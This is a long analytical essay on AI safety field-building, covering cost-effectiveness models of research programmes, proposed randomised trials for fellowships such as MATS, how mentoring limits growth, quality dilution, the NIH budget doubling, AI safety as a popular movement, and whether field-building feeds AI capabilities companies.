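| Ability | Skill compared with the average machine learning researcher | 1 at conference events |
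| Research time | Share of a 2,000-hour year spent on research | 1 for full-time research |
| Relevance | Value of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | 10 for hidden "trojan" behaviours in models |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's peak | About 0.5 midway through a doctorate |
| Time discount | Value of later research | Falls by 20% a year |
| Chance of staying in AI | Probability that the person hasn't left | Falls over the career |

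A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs produced with it minus the number produced without it. In the model's simplest example, a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 scientists' work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Each scientist would produce 0.6 QARYs with the programme and none without it, so the benefit is 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The modellers then replaced these simple assumptions one at a time. For two events at NeurIPS, an informal social and a workshop with paper prizes, the results changed as follows.

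| Benefit in QARYs | Social | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of participants, at 0.6 each | 180 | 340 |
| After adjusting for their roles | 400 | 710 |
| After adjusting for ability and relevance | 2,100 | 5,200 |
| After adjusting for productivity, leaving AI and delay | 150 | 360 |
| Cost | $5,200 | $110,000 |
| QARYs per $1 million | 29,000 | 3,300 |

The last figure for the social is 150 divided by its cost in millions of dollars, 0.0052. The workshop produced 2.4 times the benefit but cost 21 times as much, mostly because of its $100,000 prize fund. When the modellers cut the fund by $75,000, the workshop's estimated cost-effectiveness rose to 7,000.

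Cost explains the gap only because the modellers assumed that the two events had similar effects per person, roughly 0.5 QARYs for the social and about 0.6 for the workshop. Yet they counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes as an attendee. If the social's effect per attendee were a tenth as large, it would score about 2,900, slightly below the workshop.

One reader who examined the code thought half a year of research was a surprisingly large gain to assume from a social, and asked where the number came from. The reader also noticed that the code divided a total by 400 attendees when its other settings implied about 312. Another reader asked which inputs were based on evidence from the programmes and which on the Center's own opinions, and was puzzled by the figures for ability. The modellers say that most inputs were guesses made after "a short moment of thought".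 They also calculated that switching between two plausible opinions about which research is relevant could change a result more than a thousandfold.

The time discount matters most when comparing students with professionals. At 20% a year, one year of research now is worth about six years done eight years later, when a third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate. The modellers estimated 140 QARYs per $1 million for an expensive student group and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, though they hadn't checked their assumptions with Atlas's main organisers. Both estimates include decades of work. If human research were useful for only another 1.5 years, roughly 30% of the benefit from professionals would remain, based on discounting alone, and none of the benefit from students who start research in two years.

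The results are therefore too fragile to justify moving money from workshops to socials. The method is still useful because funders who use it have to write down assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Here it shows that it is worth finding out whether socials change what attendees work on. The modellers recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't attend.

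### Programmes that have tried a trial

Career advisers have known for years that they need comparison groups. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 107 people who changed their career plans between 2011 and 2013. The organisation acknowledged possible bias and hoped for an outside evaluation, perhaps with a randomised trial.

In 2012 CFAR, the rationality organisation that recruited many early safety researchers, randomly admitted 15 applicants to an early camp and used 17 others as controls. A year later, the participants showed no clear improvement in income, happiness or exercise. The trial was so small that it could detect only very large effects, and CFAR had asked so many questions that it expected some positive results by chance.

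In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys of CFAR explains that repeating the trial would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. CFAR instead surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year after it, and 135 of 196 people completed both surveys. They had become happier and more satisfied with their work, but did not earn more or work longer hours. Without a control group, CFAR couldn't rule out that people had signed up at a low point and would have recovered anyway.

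The closest completed trials come from the animal movement. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes how the organisation randomly offered advice calls to 68 of 134 applicants and an online course to 161 of 321, and sent the rest an apology. After six months, people offered a service reported more promising career changes on several measures. But more people in the control groups did not answer the second survey, so the remaining groups were not fully comparable. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant.

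Animal Advocacy Careers also checked applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of people not answering. These results looked promising too, though 7.5 to 13 months is a short time for a career change. AI safety programmes could copy this method cheaply.

Career programmes in other fields have found ways to use lotteries. COOP Careers' *Randomized control trial FAQs* explains to partners and alumni how a lottery will help test its fellowship for underemployed graduates. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a plan for Pursuit, a selective software training programme in New York, in *Randomization’s capacity for flexibility*. Pursuit would interview applicants as usual, then randomly admit two thirds of those it judged qualified. The trial hadn't started when J-PAL wrote about it.

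No AI safety talent programme appears to have published such a trial. But ML4Good, which runs training bootcamps, came closer after the 2026 audit by publishing an impact assessment that included its survey's response rate and a full cost per outcome. It said it aimed to add a comparison with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

### A test for a large fellowship

MATS is large enough to run a useful trial. It could fill about 95 places in each cohort as usual. For each of another 30 places, a mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and a lottery would choose between them. The tenth cohort's waiting list included 63 people whom mentors had ranked, so there should be enough suitable applicants. MATS would ask for consent on the application form and record in advance how it would measure success.

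The main outcome could be full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision. An outsider could check it from public profiles without knowing who had attended. The following formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people without a place who enter the field, and p₂ is the share of people offered one.

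| Without a place | With a place | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 384 |

With three cohorts a year, filling 30 places in each by lottery would give MATS two groups of 90 within a year, enough to detect an increase of 20 percentage points. But if 30% of the losers got the same benefit from another fellowship, the difference between the groups would shrink to 14 points, and MATS would need about twice as many people to detect it. A smaller trial could find no significant difference even if the fellowship worked.

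Kidd objects that top mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their fellows, and that every cohort matters if little time is left. Drawing lots only between applicants whom the same mentor likes equally would address much of the first objection. The second is stronger, because a trial that began in 2027 would produce results in 2029, perhaps after AI has replaced most junior researchers.

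Thomas-Walters proposes a study of past applicants that could be finished in weeks. It would compare people just above an admission cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. If selectors can barely tell the two groups apart, a large gap in their later careers is probably due to the programme. Some evidence suggests that selectors can't tell them apart. She cites a senior researcher who compared his early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. Of the two who did best, he had first rated one below average and the other only somewhat above it.

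MATS has the records for such a study, but before the tenth cohort it mostly let each research group review its own applicants, so there was no single cut-off. An evaluator would have to compare the lowest-ranked applicants each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked ones that mentor rejected. Smaller programmes, such as ARENA with about 30 participants, would need to pool their data and have past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using it. Since a programme could run the analysis privately and publish only a flattering result, it should announce the method first and give the data to an outsider.

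Neither design would measure the effect on the strongest applicants, because selectors would never leave their admission to a lottery. An ML4Good organiser said the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 together. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right, but Hobbhahn's account of Apollo suggests otherwise. The results would therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but would not settle whether the programme should exist.

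Coefficient Giving is well placed to start this. Its careers team reports in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) that funding applicants monitored their results in very different ways, and says it may help set clearer standards. The simplest useful standard would be for every large fellowship to keep its rankings of applicants, ask them for permission to follow their careers, and report what happened to those it narrowly rejected.

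## Setting the pace of growth without losing quality

Many AI safety programmes turn away most of their applicants, and several large donors want to give more. The field could therefore grow faster. Critics of fast growth worry about quality dilution, a term they use for at least four different problems.

| Problem | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Lower average skill | Newer recruits score worse on the same work test, or experts who don't know the dates rate their papers lower |
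| Weaker understanding of why AI might be dangerous | Newer recruits give worse answers to the same questions, without help from the internet or an AI model |
| Drift towards easy topics | More projects go to subjects that give quick results, while experts' views of what matters stay the same |
| Crowding that hides good ideas | Reviewers spend less time on each paper, and researchers cite famous papers more and new ones less |

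A programme can have one problem without the others. For example, it might recruit better programmers who understand the risks less well. If 50 mediocre researchers join 100 excellent ones and do some useful work, the average quality of researchers falls but the total amount of useful work rises. The field loses only if the newcomers damage its reputation or use up something the others need, such as grants, readers' attention or mentors' time.

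### How fast mentors can train their successors

Kidd has written that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that training often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. A simple formula shows how this limits growth:

new seniors per senior per year = p × k ÷ T

Here k is the number of juniors each senior supervises at a time, T is the number of years training takes, and p is the share of juniors who become seniors. With illustrative values of k = 2, T = 4 and p = 0.5, the senior group grows by about 25% a year, or 28% with continuous compounding, as new seniors take on juniors of their own. With the same T and p and continuous compounding, growth of 40% a year would need about 2.7 juniors per senior.

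Even this is optimistic, because in a growing field more juniors are near the start of their training than near the end. If training takes exactly four years, each senior's two juniors yield one new senior in that time. The group then doubles every four years, which is growth of only 19% a year. Growth of 40% a year would need almost six juniors per senior.

| Illustrative case | Yearly growth by the formula, compounded | Yearly growth if everyone takes the full training time |
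|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 28% | 19% |
| Training takes two years | 65% | 41% |
| Each senior supervises four juniors | 65% | 32% |
| Each senior supervises four juniors, but only a quarter become seniors | 28% | 19% |
| Outside hires add 10% to the senior group each year | 42% | 28% |

If doubling the number of juniors halves their chance of success, the field grows no faster and twice as many people spend four years in training. AI assistants could answer technical questions and speed up experiments, which could shorten training or let each senior supervise more people. But they could also slow growth, because a mentor who can hand experiments to AI agents has less reason to take on a junior, and juniors who leave the thinking to agents may never develop the judgement that a senior needs. Hiring experienced scientists from neighbouring fields would add seniors sooner than training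 juniors would.

MATS has grown mainly by finding more mentors. The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, about three fellows each, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. By 2026, MATS had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. This is a safer way to grow than giving each mentor more fellows, if the new mentors are good. MATS also employs research managers to support fellows, and the median mentor in 2023–24 reported getting 10% more done because of these managers. *MATS mentor selection* reports that the winter 2024–25 programme took 77 fellows, and that MATS had hoped to bring in more mentors and fellows.

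The field may already be close to the limit of how many new researchers it can supervise. If the 2,000 people expected to complete research fellowships in 2026 spend three months each, about 500 will be in training at any time. If half of the 600 technical staff McAleese counted in 2025 can supervise, they would have an average of 1.7 fellows each, on top of any junior colleagues or doctoral students.

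A field that trains people this quickly must also keep growing to employ them. *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2013) calculates that an American engineering professor graduates 7.8 PhDs in a career, only one of whom can take over the professor's post. This means that 12.8% of graduates can get academic jobs in a system that has stopped growing. With the starting values above, an AI safety researcher who supervised people for 30 years would train 15 juniors, seven or eight of whom would qualify as seniors.

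### Arguments for restraint

In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), Ryan Kidd responded to critics who said that rapid growth would produce more researchers than jobs, send some of them into capabilities work, and fill the field with people who were naive or too ready to defer to others. MATS considered all three concerns real. On jobs, Kidd replied that three alumni had already started teams or organisations that hired other researchers. To discourage deference, MATS made fellows write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed, and housed people from different research groups together.

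In 2023 MATS required fellows to know as much as someone who had taken an introductory AI safety course, but it seems to have dropped this safeguard since then. Simon Lermen, who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts, recalled in 2025 that the fourth had to take such a course beforehand but the eighth did not.

Lermen thought the eighth cohort was slightly weaker. Some of its members seemed never to have thought seriously about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, though he believed most were very concerned. This is milder than Oliver Habryka's claim that about half of fellows could hardly explain the risk. Lermen met some excellent people in the eighth cohort, but remembered the fourth as having both more people who greatly impressed him and more who were very incompetent. He suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why training a system through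 rewards might lead it to seek power.

One commenter objected that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field mainly needs people with technical skill. Someone can build useful research tools without worrying about extinction. The commenter later conceded that mentors may choose whoever will finish their current project, and that MATS might need to give more weight to what fellows will do afterwards. But applicants could easily prepare answers to Lermen's questions. MATS could avoid this by giving the questions as an anonymous test to fellows it has already admitted, who would have little reason to cheat. The results would show whether understanding was falling from one cohort to the next.

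### Arguments for speed

AI safety still has few people for the size of the problem, so a new researcher can often find an important question that nobody else is studying. If the value of a field's work rises with the logarithm of its size, growing from 1,000 to 2,000 people adds as much value as growing from 10,000 to 20,000. Each additional person would add ten times as much value in the smaller field as in the larger one.

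Talent may also be very unequal. MATS staff thought it plausible in 2023 that most of a cohort's impact came from one to five fellows, and selectors are poor at predicting who those fellows will be. Suppose two of a programme's 100 fellows become outstanding researchers. If the programme admits another 100 people and only one of them becomes outstanding, it produces three outstanding researchers instead of two. The fellows' average quality falls, but the field is probably better off.

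This argument works only if the additional fellows don't weaken everyone's training. If less supervision per fellow cut everyone's chances by a third, the programme would be back to two outstanding researchers. Selection matters too. One of Lermen's readers guessed, while admitting it was mostly speculation, that the early cohorts were weaker on average but more varied, and so produced more people at the very top. If so, selecting hard for coding skill could raise the average but still exclude some of the people who would have become the field's best researchers.

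Anthropic's shareholders may soon give large sums to AI safety, which is another reason to grow the field quickly. One of Bergal's readers argued that good people and projects would then become scarcer than money, and that programmes should start early because they take time to produce results. The amount and timing of these donations depend on the share price and on what a fairly small number of people decide.

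Kidd tied the pace of growth to AI timelines. He wrote in 2023 that more careful, step-by-step research would be wiser if advanced AI were a long way off, because rapid growth carried real risks. MATS expected it sooner, so it tried to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent. If timelines are short, some harms of fast growth matter less, such as a shortage of jobs in ten years, but poor supervision still matters because it immediately reduces what people can do.

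### What MATS's records show

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares the scores mentors gave fellows in four MATS cohorts. These scores are the best available record of quality over time.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

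MATS sees no clear improvement or decline in ratings, and suggests that keeping them steady while cohorts grew is a kind of improvement. But the number of fellows with ratings hardly rose, so the figures are weak evidence of whether growth affected quality. The increase in ratings for the ninth cohort is larger than chance would usually produce, but it may come from a change in method, since MATS had no overall score for that cohort and had to construct one.

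Steady ratings could hide a real change, partly because different mentors rated different cohorts. A mentor who cares mainly about experiments may give an 8 to someone whom an earlier mentor would have given a 6. Scores also bunch together. One mentor said he gave 7s and 8s to people he was excited about, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified.

The ratings are least useful for judging whether fellows understand the risks. Mentors scored knowledge of AI safety separately, but that score mostly reflected their general impression of the fellow. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that this impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in all four scores. Habryka asked whether MATS had figures for the same mentors over several cohorts, which would remove one source of error.

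There is better evidence that research topics have changed, but it is hard to say whether they have become easier. To illustrate MATS's shift from theory to experiments, one of Lermen's readers counted six mentors in an early cohort who studied what it is for a system to pursue goals, and only two in a much larger recent programme. In a timeline of 323 events in the field's history, foundational and strategic work also fell, from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. However, the first period contains only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly.

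This shift could be a sign of progress, because researchers now have capable models to test, whereas in 2010 they had only arguments. It could also reflect career incentives. A mentor who toured a recent MATS poster session thought most projects were shallow. He blamed the fact that fellows benefit most from results an employer can easily recognise, and began choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Programmes can also correct an imbalance between subjects. One participant estimated that a third to a half of the fifth cohort's projects were on one kind of interpretability, and MATS then decided to reduce that subject's dominance.

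### What happens in very large fields

Other sciences have longer records than AI safety, but they don't establish how fast a field should grow. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* concludes that "the optimal ways to grow a new field remain unclear". The best evidence on crowding comes from *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

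They expected new ideas to do worse in large fields for two reasons. Overloaded readers judge a paper by its connection to work they already know, which discourages authors from straying far from that work. When many new ideas appear at once, they also compete for attention, so none has time to spread gradually through the field.

| Papers published in a field per year | Share that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it |
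|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

Chu and Evans classify a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it drew on. They found that the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields than in small ones. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

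These patterns don't prove that size causes stagnation. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans discuss the possibility that a young field explores many ideas, settles on a productive one, and then grows because of it. They found an effect of size beyond that of time, but could not rule out this explanation. A field that builds steadily on a good idea may also be making excellent progress.

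With 999 papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2026, AI safety is near the small end of their scale. At 40% growth a year, it would take almost seven years to reach 10,000. But safety researchers also compete for reviewers and readers with the rest of machine learning, which is far larger. AI agents could make the crowding worse even with no new recruits, since they can already test methods faster than people can read about them. Prizes for neglected questions, or paid reviewers who look for unusual ideas, would address this problem more directly than admitting fewer fellows.

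### When American biomedical research doubled its budget

The US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, is an example of what can happen when funding grows quickly and then stops growing. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen's *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) found no dramatic surge in good research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising each year, but not much faster than before.

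Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, show where some of the money went.

| | 1995–1998 average | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant applications | 24,355 | 34,710 |
| Grants awarded | 7,080 | 10,393 |
| Success rate | 29% | 30% |

Grant applications to the agency rose almost exactly as fast as its awards, so an applicant's chances hardly changed. Hur and colleagues also used national surveys to compare postdoctoral researchers before and during the increase in funding. Postdocs stayed longer in temporary jobs during the increase, but their average output of papers did not change significantly. The surveys counted papers from the previous five years, including some from before the increase, so the study may have missed later gains. *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, a study of the biomedical job market, notes that the number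 of permanent faculty posts did not grow along with the number of postdocs.

The worst effects of the rapid growth in the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget came after 2003, when the growth stopped. By 2007 the budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level after inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the NIH cut new awards by 20% between 2003 and 2006, yet applications kept rising because researchers who feared for their laboratories applied repeatedly. People who had trained during the boom suffered most. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) blames the long-held assumption that the field would grow forever. Alberts and his colleagues argue that fierce competition pushed scientists towards safe projects with quick results. Marc Kirschner and Harold Varmus, two of the four who wrote the paper, had argued in 1993 for doubling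 the budget, and Varmus was running the NIH when the increase began.

Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and attributes part of the damage to the plateau that followed. Nobody can observe what a slower increase would have achieved. Still, Freeman and Van Reenen make a good case that costs rise faster than output when a field expands quickly, because training people takes time.

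An AI safety foundation can save part of an unusually large donation and use it to pay people if later gifts fall short, whereas the agency was under pressure to spend each year's budget within the year. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed a similar reserve for universities. Saving has a drawback if the next two years matter most, so a funder might reasonably spend quickly on experienced people and existing teams, while promising new recruits only as many years of support as it has money for. The funder should also slow down if mentors begin to refuse fellows they would once have accepted, or if graduates take longer to find work.

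### Should AI safety become a popular movement?

Members of the public can write to politicians or join a protest without taking up a mentor's time, so a popular movement could grow much faster than a research field. The main danger is that its message changes as it grows. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht urged safety advocates not to build one. He thinks a large movement needs simple demands and can't easily change them, whereas useful AI policies change with the technology. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for instance, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025.

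Leicht expects people who joined the AI safety movement over jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies to take it over, because there is no measure of whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could see whether deaths were falling.

He also thinks organised support would be less convincing to politicians. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, in his view partly because public opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. Radical protesters can make moderates look reasonable, but only when the public sees the two as separate, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

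Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that safety advocates need allies who care about jobs, surveillance and children, because extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He says Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and the groups that organise will shape them.

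The Senate vote supports part of each argument. Popular pressure worked, but it came mainly through populists such as Steve Bannon, and Leicht says the protest group PauseAI contributed very little. Transformer reports a case that illustrates Leicht's worry about reputations. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words. The article cites the climate movement to suggest that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence. That is plausible, but the history of one movement is weak evidence.

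Leicht and McCoy disagree less than they appear to. Leicht would support narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people, or artists concerned about copyright. McCoy wants to bring such constituencies into an alliance. They mainly disagree about whether AI safety organisations should build and lead that alliance. A donor could fund several narrow groups openly, let each choose its own demands, and keep them separate from the research organisations it supports. Opponents would still cite the funding, but their case would be weaker if the groups had existed before the grants and sometimes disagreed with the donor.

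## The risk of supplying talent to companies that build more capable AI

Field-building can speed up the AI development it is meant to make safer. Most directly, someone may learn machine learning through a safety programme and then take a job training larger models. Warnings about powerful AI can also convince people that it is possible and that they should build it before someone less careful does. A company with a respected safety team may find it easier to hire engineers and reassure politicians, even if everyone on the team does useful work.

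Alumni surveys can identify people who take jobs making AI more capable, but they don't show whether a talk about AI risk inspired someone to start an AI company, or how many engineers joined a company because its safety team eased their doubts.

### How worry about AI helped start three companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began partly out of concern about AI. Many of their backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it, according to a New York Times history summarised in Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*.

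Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written about the dangers of machine intelligence before the company began in 2010. That year he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. There they met Peter Thiel, a major donor to the institute. Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn also invested.

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so he may have exaggerated. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could not have caused its founding, because the grant was made in 2017.

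Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical essay, describes how two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, explained their plans in 2022. Dario Amodei thought Anthropic needed models close to the state of the art to study their safety problems, but shouldn't race ahead of other companies or encourage hype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led the next.

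The connection is strongest for Anthropic, because its founders and early investors had close ties to the safety community. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his youth and might have found other investors. In all three cases, the influence came mainly from writing, conferences and personal contacts. Fellowships like MATS did not exist when these companies began, so the history is better evidence of the risk of spreading ideas about powerful AI than of the risk of training researchers.

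### Safety research that made AI more useful

Safety researchers also helped the companies advance after they were founded. *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research became mostly meaningless there. Dario Amodei led the work on larger language models partly because he thought alignment research needed them. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* quotes an account in which he also came to see them as perhaps the fastest path to human-level AI. Both were reasons to do the same work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

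Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers developed the method of training models on human ratings, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT. Some alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, after a colleague argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations. *What just happened?* cites a test in which people preferred a model trained on ratings to one over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. The test is good evidence that the method made models more useful, but it doesn't show how much later a popular chatbot would have appeared without it.

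ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI. It also drew researchers to safety, so it belongs on both sides of the account.

### Counting harms and benefits equally

One commenter on Bergal's 2026 case for capacity-building argued that, loosely speaking, all three companies came from efforts to reduce existential risk. The commenter was unsure whether to count the companies when judging field-building, but wrote that if they count, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

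Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. These include a long public record of altruistic concern about AI, and a community that people now turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from faster progress. But he also found it quite plausible, though not obvious, that the overall effect had been strongly negative.

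Bergal was more confident that it had been positive. She thought that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them, and that any extra time would not have led to much useful preparation. She also expected field-building to speed up AI much less in future, because so many other people and investors were now interested.

Habryka's rule is fair, but it can't settle whether the benefits or the harms are larger. That depends mostly on what people would have done with more time. If ChatGPT had come out later, safety research might also have grown later, which supports Bergal's view. But some policies and experiments take years however many people work on them, and even one more year would be valuable if the forecasts of late 2026 are right. Bergal's argument about future programmes is stronger than her judgement of the past, because one more engineer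 makes less difference to an industry that is already huge.

### When a programme breaks even

Another commenter used invented numbers to defend field-building. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500).

This improvement doesn't show that the programme did more good than harm. Let S be the number of recruits who go into safety and v the good each does. Let C be the number who go into capabilities and h the harm each does. Then:

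net benefit = S × v − C × h

The programme does more good than harm when S ÷ C is greater than h ÷ v. In the example, S and C are equal, so the programme helps only if a safety recruit does more good than a capabilities recruit does harm. If the harm were three times as large as the good, the programme would add 500 units of good and 1,500 of harm, a net loss even though the ratio had improved.

The ratio would be the right measure under the narrow assumption that doubling the number of capabilities researchers halves the time left for safety research and has no other effect. The total safety research done in that time would then depend only on the ratio, and would rise by 43% in the example. But governments also need time to prepare, and adding safety researchers doesn't give them more.

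In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Ryan Kidd of MATS estimated that the break-even point was one more typical MATS fellow working on safety for every 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. He thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation", while safety had more easy problems left. In the 2026 discussion, a commenter put the break-even ratio closer to 1:100, though they did not think 1:10 was crazy. The commenter was almost certainly Kidd, since they were updating his estimate and called MATS alumni "our alumni".

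The 1:100 ratio means that one new safety researcher would make up for 100 new capabilities researchers. The commenter also reported that MATS alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job (8:1). The table also lists safety first in every ratio.

| Figure | Capabilities people per safety person |
|---|---|
| Whole field in the example, before and after | 10, then 7 |
| New recruits in the example | 1 |
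| MATS alumni with alignment or capabilities jobs, 2024 survey | 0.03 |
| MATS alumni, later figure | 0.125 |
| Break-even point, Kidd in 2023 | 5 to 10 |
| Break-even point, 2026 comment | 100, or possibly 10 |

A programme does more good than harm if its safety recruits do more good in total than its capabilities recruits do harm. MATS easily meets this test on either of Kidd's estimates. At a ratio of 8:1 safety to capabilities recruits, it would do net harm only if the average capabilities recruit did more than eight times as much harm as the average safety recruit did good.

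### How far to trust the MATS figures

The 1.4% of respondents who worked on capabilities in 2024 was one person out of 72. MATS later listed three such alumni, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. If nobody else answered late, the share would be 3 out of 74, or about 4%. The survey's low response rate also makes the figure less certain, because alumni who had moved into capabilities may have been less willing to say so to a safety programme.

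The later ratio of 8:1 means that one in nine of the alumni in either kind of job worked on capabilities. That is a larger share than in 2024, but the comment didn't include the number of people counted or MATS's criteria for classifying their jobs. The increase could reflect more alumni moving to capabilities work or a different way of counting.

Kidd's break-even estimates are more doubtful than the counts. They concern typical capabilities researchers, but two of the three alumni on the list worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and work on it contributes far more to powerful AI than work on an ordinary image generator. Kidd also leads a programme that looks better the more he values safety recruits.

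A few people can also have much larger effects than the average suggests. If MATS produced 800 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, the safety researchers would offset 4,000 typical capabilities researchers on Kidd's lowest estimate. But a single graduate who founded a company like Anthropic might cancel much of that benefit.

The ratio also depends on what counts as safety work. If four of every eight safety recruits were doing work that mostly sped up AI, the ratio would fall from 8:1 to 4:5. Another commenter worried about alignment methods that work on today's models but fail on much more capable ones. Such methods would help companies sell their products without solving the problem of aligning the more capable models.

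However, some of the people who went into capabilities would have done so without MATS. Kidd wrote that most fellows in 2023 were graduate students in technical subjects, and he believed most would have worked in AI anyway. MATS does no additional harm by training someone who would have joined a capabilities team regardless, and if it diverts such a person to safety, capabilities teams have one fewer researcher. MATS tried to put off people who only wanted an AI job by paying less than industry internships and asking applicants hard questions about safety. Lower pay may deter them less if applicants now see the fellowship as a way to get a well-paid job at an AI company.

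The figures make it unlikely that MATS does net harm through graduates taking capabilities jobs. They provide much less evidence about the effect of sending safety researchers to the same companies.

### The dispute over 80,000 Hours' job board

80,000 Hours has listed vacancies at AI companies on its job board for years. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that some were unrelated to safety and looked like lobbying or engineering support. Its author had already written to the organisation's staff about the risks. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, of 80,000 Hours, defended such listings, arguing that even a non-safety job at a leading AI company could be the best next step for some readers.

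That spring, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, saying it had given their work too little support, and the company dissolved their team. News also came out that OpenAI had used departing employees' shares to pressure them not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours then limited its OpenAI job listings to roles in information security and roles working directly on safety.

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) wanted 80,000 Hours to go further and stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill to keep their own judgement, which a public advertisement can't select for. The job board's manager, who had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, replied that the board listed opportunities to do good and did not endorse employers.

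One commenter asked who would benefit from the listings, since anyone able to do valuable safety research at OpenAI must already have heard of the company. This is a good argument for dropping research jobs, but as the commenter acknowledged, it is weaker for security jobs, because security specialists might not otherwise think of applying. Others said OpenAI would fill the posts anyway, perhaps with people who cared less about safety.

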